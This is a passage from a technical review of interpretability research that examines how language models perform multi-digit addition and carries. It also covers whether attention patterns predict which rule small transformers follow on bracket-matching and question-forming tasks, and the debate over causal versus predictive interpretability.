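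Other work from 2026 suggests the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's circuits about as compactly as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Shone and Dunlap, in work for an Anthropic fellowship, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The neuron that adds "John" would seem to have no single meaning to someone who saw only the prompts that activate it. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

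Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether written descriptions of neurons can be used to predict when the neurons fire. Given the descriptions, a second model distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is easy when the neuron responds to only a narrow range of text. Predicting failures depends on distinctions that would be harder to make, such as "divisible by 100" versus "ends in 00".

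There may also be too many readable parts to follow. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's main group of neurons, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure itself.

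If Cammarata is right that networks rarely pack unrelated concepts together, interference between overlapping features is a less likely explanation for adversarial inputs. But these studies mostly concern strong activations on ordinary text. Attacks through interference rely on weak activations, so a model can do well on ordinary text without those activations and still be vulnerable.

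## Worked case: how language models add numbers

Children learn a general procedure for addition: add the units, carry if necessary, then move one column to the left. A language model that answers "147 + 255 =" straight away can't take these steps in order. It writes from left to right, so it often has to produce the 4 in 402 before it reaches the units column, where the carry begins. Researchers who have looked inside models have variously described the models' method as a bag of heuristics, a rotation, a pair of pathways and a one-digit lookahead.

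### Finding the arithmetic neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats every whole number below 1,000 as one token, so it produces the whole answer in one step.

To find the components that matter, the researchers used interchange interventions on one attention head or MLP layer at a time, with another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", as the source. They measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from the original answer to the source prompt's answer. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied a number or the operator to the position of the equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the network accounted for most of the remaining effect at that position. When the researchers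 held everything outside this circuit of heads and MLP layers at its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

The researchers then repeated the interventions on single neurons. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers. To see what each neuron responded to, they plotted its activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the plots showed bands, stripes or grids that a person could describe with a rule.

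| Type of heuristic | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | first number is even |
| Digit pattern | the digits fit a template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | in subtraction, the neuron favours the answer 0 |
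| Multiple results (division only) | the result is one of a few values | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule. Others respond to one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. For 226 − 68, a range neuron might boost results from 150 to 180, a digit-pattern neuron might boost results that end in 8, and a modulo neuron might boost results that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

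A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. It accepted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that the neuron responded to most strongly, so the labels are approximate. A neuron labelled "first number is even" may also respond strongly to quite a few prompts where the first number is odd.

### What removing the neurons showed

Nikankin and colleagues tested their heuristic labels for neurons with two ablations. In the first, they silenced all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that the heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The model still got most of the covered prompts right, as expected if it uses a bag of heuristics, because the remaining heuristics can be enough to produce the right answer.

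For each prompt, the second ablation silenced the neurons that best matched the heuristics that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons matched to heuristics that should not apply. In Pythia, silencing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The second result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose which neurons to silence. Silencing neurons that favour answers between 150 and 180 should make 158 less likely however the model arrived at it. The ablation shows that these neurons help to write the answer. But a neuron can respond to the size of the answer only if its input already carries information about the answer, and the ablation does not show where that information comes from.

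Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the method fails on some prompts. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the failed prompts had more matching neurons, the opposite of what we would expect if the bag of heuristics were too small. But in total, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. This comes close to restating that the model got those prompts wrong, and it doesn't help predict which sums will fail.

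The heuristics built up gradually during training. The researchers examined versions of Pythia from training step 23,000, the earliest available one that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced another method, whereas small modular-addition networks memorise first and generalise later. Pythia could still have used and dropped another method before step 23,000.

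### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

They proposed that a model stores a number *a* as a helix, a line that also winds around circles:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

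The straight part records the number's size. The circle with *T* = 10 returns to the same point every ten numbers, so it records the last digit, and the circle with *T* = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they fitted a helix to its internal states. They then changed the first number in a prompt, ran the model, and replaced its state for the new number with the fitted state for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result is not explained by a helix being flexible enough to fit any data. On three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the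 models may also store other information about numbers.

In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for *a* and *b* to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method found in small networks that do modular addition. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities, but could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They add that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence.

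### Rough size and exact last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. It found that the model adds along two parallel pathways, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. According to a review of the paper, the exact pathway has features that act like entries in a lookup table. One of them is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

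For 36 + 59, the exact pathway favours numbers ending in 5, so the model reaches 95 if the rough pathway places the sum anywhere in the nineties. If the rough pathway places it just above 100 instead, the model answers 105, which is 10 too high.

The helix leads to a similar prediction. Suppose that each circle contributes equally to the score of a possible answer, and ignore the straight part. An answer that is wrong by *d* then scores

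cos(2π*d*/2) + cos(2π*d*/5) + cos(2π*d*/10) + cos(2π*d*/100)

The right answer scores 4. An answer wrong by 1 scores 1.12, but one wrong by 10 scores 3.81, because three of the four circles give it the same score as the right answer. A little noise should therefore produce errors of 10 much more often than errors of 1. The real margin between the right answer and one wrong by 10 is probably wider, since the straight part also separates 95 from 105 and the circles with longer periods are larger in GPT-J.

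### Do these accounts conflict?

The studies mostly agree about what the neurons do. A neuron that responds when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5 can equally be described as following a wave in *a* + *b* with period 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. When the fitted inputs replaced the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance those neurons contributed. Range heuristics likewise correspond to the straight part of the helix, its largest circle and Claude's rough pathway. Remainders and last digits correspond to the smaller circles and the exact pathway.

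The two accounts differ on how the model computes the sum. It could use a rotation, which is one operation that works for every pair of numbers, or a lookup table for last digits, which needs a separate entry for each of the 55 possible pairs, ignoring order. Ablation could distinguish the two, since removing one table entry should spoil only sums with that pair of last digits. The feature for 6 and 9 suggests a table, and nobody has isolated the rotation in a large model. But a complete table of last digits would still count as a general procedure for its part of the task, like the 400-row leap-year table.

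Later work, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), found more sharing between tasks in Llama 3.1 8B than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. To answer questions such as which month comes six months after August, the model works out 6 + 8 = 14 in ordinary base 10 and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a circle of 12 months. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for all the tasks tested, with separate groups for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The interpretability company Goodfire describes these groups as a general-purpose addition module. A flaw in one group should therefore cause errors in questions about months as well as in plain sums.

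A general procedure also makes mistakes when its parts are noisy, so the models' imperfect accuracy does not rule one out, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast it with the robustness of a true algorithm. Their comparison of correctly and incorrectly answered prompts fits noise better than missing rules, because the failed prompts had plenty of matching neurons and only slightly weaker support for the right answer.

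### The same sum in symbols, code and words

Models often solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita report that Llama 3 8B got 75.4% of a set of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 96.9% as Python code and 65.3% as word problems. They wanted to know whether the model uses different neurons for each format.

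They ranked the neurons in three Llama models separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in every format. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons from the top few hundred in each later layer preserved nearly all performance. Removing the shared neurons severely reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of the labeled shared addition neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in every format, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the other three operations, the figure was between 20% and 25%.

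This is good evidence that the formats share neurons late in the network. But we should expect some sharing there, because the answer to all three versions of a problem is the same number token. Neurons that make "85" a more likely output could be useful in every format even if the model worked out 85 differently in each.

Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair failures. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Using the shared neurons from roughly the top 50 in each layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that the failures mostly come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

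The transplant may simply have carried the answer in, because the researchers copied neurons from layer 16 onwards, where the model is already producing its answer. Using probes, they could read the answer from the final token more than half the time by layer 19, and 92% of the time by layer 29. In tests on symbols, nearly four-fifths of the labels on the shared addition neurons concern the result rather than the numbers being added.

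*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) shows how easily an answer can be transferred this way. Yan gave the same model two three-digit sums and replaced its state at the final token of the first with its state at the final token of the second. The model always gave the second sum's answer when the swap was made at any layer from 17 to 32, and never when it was made at layers up to 16. This swap replaced the whole state rather than selected neurons, but it covered nearly the same layers.

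A control with mismatched numbers can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the model outputs 75 for a word problem about 47 + 38, and the researchers copy in activity from a mismatched donor, a correct run of 12 + 30 in code. If the copied activity carries an answer, the model should now output 42. If it restores the circuit to a working state without changing the numbers, the model should output 85. Naganna and colleagues include mismatched donors in their design, but their discussion of the results compares only matched donors with random neurons. That comparison shows that the shared neurons matter, but not whether they carried an answer. A low repair rate with mismatched donors would be evidence against a restored working state, especially if the model often output the donor's answer.

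The 97% figure does show that the last stage of the computation works in the failing format once the right activity reaches it. So the fault must lie in what reaches those neurons or in how they respond to it. The model might have misread the word problem, or used a separate, worse method of adding. A better test would be to copy only information about the two numbers, at an earlier layer, because the model would still have to add them itself.

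### When the hundreds digit comes first

Many models split numbers into single digits and write answers one digit at a time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of MLP neurons for units, tens and hundreds, both in such models and in models that treat multi-digit numbers as single tokens. Intervening on one group could change the digit in that position. The digits are not fully independent, though. Yan found that in Llama 3 8B, an edit to the model's state that turns one tens digit into another usually fails if the hundreds digit is different, unless the experimenter first adjusts the edit's direction.

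A group of neurons that produces the hundreds digit must account for whether the tens column will carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied how far ahead models account for carries. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, and Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three digits in one token.

They trained probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers and tested them on 500 others. Each probe predicted one digit of the answer from the model's state just before the model wrote the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes predicted the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less accurately. Their accuracy on the units digit was at most 24% in any layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama, which produces all three digits at once, the probes could predict every digit.

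From this, Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models look only one digit ahead. To write the hundreds digit, the model adds up the tens column but ignores the units. It must then estimate the carry from

carry = (total of the tens digits + carry from the units) / 10, rounded down

without knowing the carry from the units. The proposed rule tries the smallest and largest possible values. If both give the same result, the rule uses it, and if they differ, it picks one at random.

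When a model adds two numbers, the units carry either 0 or 1 into the tens, and the rule ignores this carry. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, and both 13 and 14 carry 1 into the hundreds, so the rule gets the first digit of 440 right. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens come to 9 or 10 depending on the units, and the first digit is 3 or 4. The rule picks one at random, although the answer is 402. It does the same for 147 + 252, which makes 399, because the two problems have identical hundreds and tens digits. The divide-by-4 rule likewise gives the same result for 2100 and 2096.

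With four numbers, the units can carry as much as 3, so the rule is uncertain whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. For example, 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 equals 901. The tens digits add up to 28, so the tens total with the carry from the units could be anything from 28 to 31, which means carrying 2 or 3 into the hundreds. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the rule picks 8 or 9 at random as the hundreds digit.

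### Checking the predicted accuracy

The tens digits of two numbers can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and only 9 is uncertain. Four tens digits have 37 possible totals, 9 of which are uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues predicted how often the first digit would be right:

two numbers: (18 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

four numbers: (28 + 9 × 0.5) / 37 = 87.8%

The scores for two numbers, over 5,000 problems, look like a close match.

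| Model | No worked example in the prompt | One worked example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.12% | 98.04% |
| Mistral | 94.60% | 97.46% |

But the formula gives every total the same weight. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and only one adds up to 0. If the digits are uniformly random, 10% of problems are uncertain rather than 1 in 19, and the predicted accuracy falls to 95%. For four numbers, 3,000 of the 10,000 combinations of tens digits are uncertain, and the predicted accuracy falls to 85%.

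The corrected figure fits Mistral's lowest score well, but the other three scores are two or three points above it. With 5,000 problems, chance would typically move a score by only about 0.3 points. These models must have done better on the uncertain problems than the 50% the rule predicts.

A second experiment measured this directly, with 100 problems of each kind and no worked example in the prompt.

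| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units? | Example | Rule predicts | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| More than 9 | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Exactly 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The rule correctly identifies the kinds of problem that cause trouble but overstates how often the models fail on them. The first prediction is more useful to anyone looking for failures. For Mistral, the original calculation used 1 in 19 problems and a 50% error rate, which gives 2.6% wrong answers overall. The correct figures, 1 in 10 problems and Mistral's actual average error rate of 26%, give the same result because the two errors cancel. But Mistral's score of 94.60% means that 5.4% of its answers are wrong,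 which implies further mistakes that hardly appear in the targeted problems.

The last two rows also show that both models used some information about the units, even if unreliably. A model without that information would treat both kinds of problem alike. If it predicted a carry 70% of the time, it would score about 70% on the first kind and 30% on the second, and the two scores should add up to about 100% whatever the rate. Mistral's scores add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%.

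The probe results do not contradict this. The probes' best score on the units digit was well above guessing, and the units digit is more information than the model needs at this step. To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the model has to compute whether 7 + 5 produces a carry, but not that the answer ends in 2. A probe trained to detect the carry would have been a better test of the lookahead rule.

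Baeumel and colleagues report that the rule also predicts how accuracy declines as the number of operands grows, although the models fall below the prediction with 8 to 11 numbers. They treat the prediction as an upper limit. But a model that looks one digit ahead doesn't have to guess at random. With four random numbers, a tens total ending in 9 needs a carry of at least 1 from the units to carry into the hundreds, which happens 93% of the time. A total ending in 8 needs at least 2 (40%), and one ending in 7 needs 3 (2%). A model that always made the likelier guess would be right about 95% of the time overall, well above both 87.8% and 85%. A score close to either figure would therefore not show how far ahead a model looks. The targeted problems are better evidence because they change what happens in the units while keeping the number of operands the same.

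### The weak spot moves with the tokens

Llama 3 8B got at least 99% right on every kind of problem in the table. But it writes three digits at once, so its first token includes the units digit of a three-digit answer. Its high accuracy therefore doesn't establish that it handles carries properly.

Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave Llama six-digit numbers to add, so it had to write each answer in two tokens. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it must write 223 first. The hundreds digits, 3 and 6, add to 9, so whether the thousands digit is 2 or 3 depends on a carry from the tens column. Llama's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such problems. It had no comparable trouble when the hundreds column produced the carry by itself, as in 111,721 + 111,435. So to predict which sums a model will get wrong, a researcher needs to know how it splits numbers into tokens as well as the rule it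 follows.

### Current models

Baeumel and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, that answered without written working. They left open whether larger models look further ahead. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kinds of heuristics in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They usually work through hard problems in writing before they answer, and many can run a program to do the arithmetic. Written working removes the problem of order, because a model that starts with "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" can read each carry from its own text before it works out the hundreds digit. Such a model should get 147 + 255 right. A short lookahead could still cause errors when a model writes the answer to a long sum in one go as part of a larger calculation. A tester could look for these errors with pairs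 of sums that differ only in whether a carry passes through a column whose digits add up to nine.

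## Predicting which rule a model will follow on new inputs

The lookahead rule for addition came from a close study of how models handle carries. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small networks on a task that two different rules solve equally well. They recorded where each network's attention went on ordinary inputs and used this to predict which rule the network would follow on a new kind of input. This was less laborious than the carry study because they did not have to work out how any network carried out its rule.

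### Two rules for brackets

The networks read a string of up to 40 round brackets and answered "yes" or "no". Let depth(*j*) be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first *j* symbols. For a string of *n* symbols, the rules are

counting rule: "yes" if depth(*n*) = 0

nesting rule: "yes" if depth(*n*) = 0 and depth(*j*) ≥ 0 for every *j* from 1 to *n*

The counting rule checks only that the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could learn either rule and make no mistakes in training. The new strings satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule. If the task is to recognise proper nesting, counting is a heuristic and the new strings are separating inputs.

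| String | Depth after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First symbol is "(" | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | ordinary |
| (()( | 1, 2, 1, 2 | no | no | yes | ordinary |
| )()) | −1, 0, −1, −2 | no | no | no | ordinary |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no | yes | new |
| )(() | −1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | no | new |

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (including none). Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, so weights that do nothing useful tend to shrink. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training strings. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy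 on ordinary strings they had not seen.

### Three clusters of behaviour

The researchers gave each network 1,000 new strings for which the nesting rule requires the answer "no", and scored it by the share it answered that way. A network would score 0% if it counted and 100% if it checked nesting.

The networks formed three clusters when plotted by their answers. Those in the first cluster counted. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had a single layer. The second cluster leaned towards nesting. Twenty-eight networks scored at least 90%, but only three applied the nesting rule to every string. The third cluster consisted of 18 one-layer networks that scored about 55% and gave almost identical answers. They output "yes" if the first symbol was an opening bracket and "no" if it was a closing one.

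Li and colleagues interpret the clusters as evidence that networks follow one systematic rule or another, not a blend. This interpretation fits the one-layer networks best. Three-layer networks varied enormously, and only 53% of all the networks settled on counting or nesting, with scores that stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for the rest of training. Many of the others may not follow any single rule.

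The training settings had a large effect on which rule a network learned. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count, while two-layer networks mostly tended towards the nesting rule. But among networks with identical settings, different starting weights or data order could shift the score by more than 90 percentage points, so a developer who knew the settings might still not know which rule a network had learned.

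### Attention that follows depth

The networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave from that marker to each bracket. A position is a violation if its depth is negative. On the ordinary string "())))(", the last four positions are violations and the first two are not. A head tracks depth on this string if it gives each of the last four more attention than either of the first two, or if it gives each of them less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

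No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had a hierarchical head on ordinary strings, 96% answered most of the new strings as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the networks that did so had no such head on ordinary strings. This is unsurprising because earlier work had shown that a transformer can balance brackets with its attention spread evenly over the string.

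A stricter test is to try the sign on networks that were not used to choose it. The researchers measured the probability that it ranks a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, where guessing would give 0.5. They compared the hierarchical heads with two other predictors. One combined simple statistics of attention, such as how far along the string it was centred, without using depth. The other used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay.

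| Predictor | Unseen networks, settings mixed at random | Unseen networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, the training settings were the best predictor, so there was no need to examine the networks' internals. Attention became useful when the settings were new. It predicted less well in the second column than in the first, perhaps partly because the second column leaves out the one-layer networks, which are easy to classify. The statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so the prediction did not require understanding what the attention patterns meant.

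### Forming questions in English

In a later version of the paper, Li and colleagues added a second task, in which a language model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question. A model could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). In the training questions, the first auxiliary was also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules gave the same result. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the hierarchical rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the linear rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

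The researchers studied 79 models with six layers and about 19 million parameters, which differed almost only in their random starting points and data order. All were perfect on ordinary sentences. The sign this time was an attention head in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary when the question was due to begin. To count, a head had to put more than 20% of its attention there in at least 80% of ordinary sentences, and 59 models had such a head.

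Of those 59, 76% favoured the hierarchical rule on new sentences, and these made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head favoured the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. The head is therefore informative, but this result is much weaker than the bracket result. Predictions based on the head would be right about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for guessing "hierarchical" for every model.

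### Heads that predict the rule and hinder it

Li and colleagues ablated these attention patterns to test whether the networks relied on them. They made every head in a bracket network attend equally to all the preceding symbols and left everything else unchanged. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average. It often changed the score on new strings a great deal, and whether the score rose or fell depended on the type of hierarchical head.

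A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. Networks that had these heads on the new strings became worse at applying the nesting rule after the ablation, as we would expect if the heads help carry it out. A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and more to the other positions if it does not. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at applying the nesting rule when the researchers flattened the heads' attention. Yet the presence of either type predicted about equally well whether a network would follow the nesting rule, and most of the networks with hierarchical heads on ordinary strings had only the sign-matching type.

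A possible reason these heads interfere is that the new strings all end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head attends least to the violations. In "())(", for example, it attends least to the third bracket, which is the only evidence that the string is badly nested. Spreading attention evenly gives that bracket the same weight as the others.

The heads could still predict the rule because both depend on the same quantity. A head can sort positions by the sign of their depth only if an earlier layer has computed the depth, or something close to it, which the nesting rule also needs. A sign-matching head is therefore evidence that the network has computed this quantity, even though the head itself uses it poorly on the new strings. Li and colleagues themselves conjecture that the heads are either by-products of learning the nesting rule or useful mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar inputs.

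Flattening every head at once cannot show what a particular head does, because a head that seems harmful might merely tend to occur alongside others that matter more. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects that followed the same pattern. In the question-forming models, however, ablating the predictive heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on ordinary sentences perfect. These heads predicted the rule but neither supported nor hindered it, so the paper treats the bracket result as proof that a predictive head can be harmful, not as a general pattern.

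The ablation's effect on a bracket network's accuracy on ordinary strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on new strings. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on ordinary inputs but become unreliable on unusual ones. That possibility is also a reason to be wary of circuits that researchers have tested only on ordinary inputs.

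### The first-symbol heuristic

The 18 networks that answered according to the first symbol are the stranger case, because their answers to ordinary strings showed no sign of that heuristic. They got more than 99% of those strings right. The heuristic alone would get a quarter wrong, since the correct answer is "no" for half of the strings, and half of those begin with an opening bracket.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a vestigial circuit, a mechanism learned early in training that no longer affects a network's answers on ordinary inputs but can still affect them on unusual ones. Their evidence is indirect and comes from the networks' answers and training histories. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, and no one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up this way. Many one-layer networks that finished by counting had also scored about 55%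 during training. In the saved versions that the researchers could check, one-layer networks with that score almost always answered according to the first symbol. Deeper networks sometimes reached the same score without following this heuristic, so the score alone does not show that a network is using it.

The paper's account is that the network learns to suppress the heuristic on ordinary strings but not on new ones. A single rule would produce the same answers:

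"yes" if depth(*n*) = 0 and the first symbol is "("

On ordinary strings, the second condition never changes the answer, because every ordinary string with equal numbers of brackets is properly nested and so begins with an opening one. The new strings always meet the first condition, so the second determines the answer. This rule matches the 18 networks on every kind of string in the table, so it may be misleading to say that a hidden heuristic takes over. The networks could be running both checks all the time, with the second redundant on ordinary strings. Training on ordinary strings doesn't push a network to drop a redundant check, but weight decay does.

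The network's confidence could distinguish the two accounts. If the first-symbol check always contributes to the total, the network should give "no" slightly lower confidence for an unbalanced string that begins with an opening bracket than for one that begins with a closing bracket. This test needs only ordinary strings, and it follows Tinbergen's advice to compare the strength of responses, not just whether they occur.

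The leftover check helps here if the goal is to test nesting. A string that begins with a closing bracket is badly nested, so the check catches about 55% of the new strings, while pure counting catches none.

Other work has found competing rules inside a single network more directly. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the question task, then searched for sets of attention heads that follow one rule when the other heads are switched off. One half-trained model moved the right auxiliary in only 30% of new sentences. Switching off some of its heads raised that score to 100%. Switching off a different set lowered it to 0%, while the model still scored 100% on ordinary sentences, as the linear rule would. The set that follows the linear rule became detectable after about 6,000 training steps, and the set that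 follows the hierarchical rule after about 9,000. Both generally remained detectable until the end of training, even as the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule.

The search used a few new sentences to choose the heads, so it might have created the rules instead of finding them. But the same search failed on networks with random weights. It also failed to find a linear set in models whose training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, even after the researchers tried 128 versions of the search. In these experiments, a modest number of such examples in training kept the linear rule from forming.

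Later training may be less effective once a mechanism exists. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examined Llama and Gemma models after training meant to stop misleading cues from changing their answers. The training reduced the cues' effect, but the models still made some errors, mostly with cues it had not covered. Intervening on the heads that originally carried the cue corrected 60% to 91% of those errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers, so the old circuit was still in use. With two of the training methods, most of the improvement came from changes in earlier layers.

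The first-symbol check doesn't affect the model's answer on ordinary strings, but it decides the answer on new ones. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* compares unused leftovers of training to junk DNA, which makes up much of the genome without affecting the organism. That comparison makes the check seem safer than it is.

### Does a useful sign have to be a cause?

In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, an early report on the bracket networks, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already challenged the idea that only causal intervention can explain what a model does. The later paper defends this position using instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting what we observe, whether or not the things they describe are real. Li and colleagues also point to genetics, where comparing identical and fraternal twins is valuable although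 nobody intervenes on a gene, and where editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes and mislead the experimenter.

Another precedent comes from medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they knew the pathways involved. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for similar markers in image classifiers. They measured the shape of the cloud of points that each class of image forms in a network's last layer before the output. Networks that compressed these clouds too much tended to do worse when the researchers reused their features to classify new kinds of object.

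Chou and colleagues found this pattern in medium-sized networks and then applied it to pairs of public models. The two models in each pair shared a design, and the newer one was more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image collection. The markers picked the model that did better on other image collections in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. Always choosing the less accurate model would have been right about 63% of the time, so the markers' real advantage is smaller than the 37% figure suggests. The markers also did not predict how well networks cope with blurred or noisy versions of familiar images, for which ordinary accuracy was the best guide.

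That failure illustrates the main objection, which is that a correlation may hold under one kind of change and not another. Unless we know why it holds, we cannot tell in advance which changes will break it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful predictor justifies wider conclusions only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the same tests and fail elsewhere. They accept that prediction without such evidence may be enough for exploration, but they think developers of safety-critical systems have to ask why a method works and when it will stop working. Huang and colleagues found some support for this in language models, where the most robust predictors of whether an individual answer would be correct were features with a distinctive causal role.

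Evidence from inside a model can also be ambiguous in the same way as the training data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training examples contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to doctors or to men, and no training example could show which. A similar ambiguity occurred in the bracket networks, where a quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on ordinary strings turned out to be violation detectors on the new ones.

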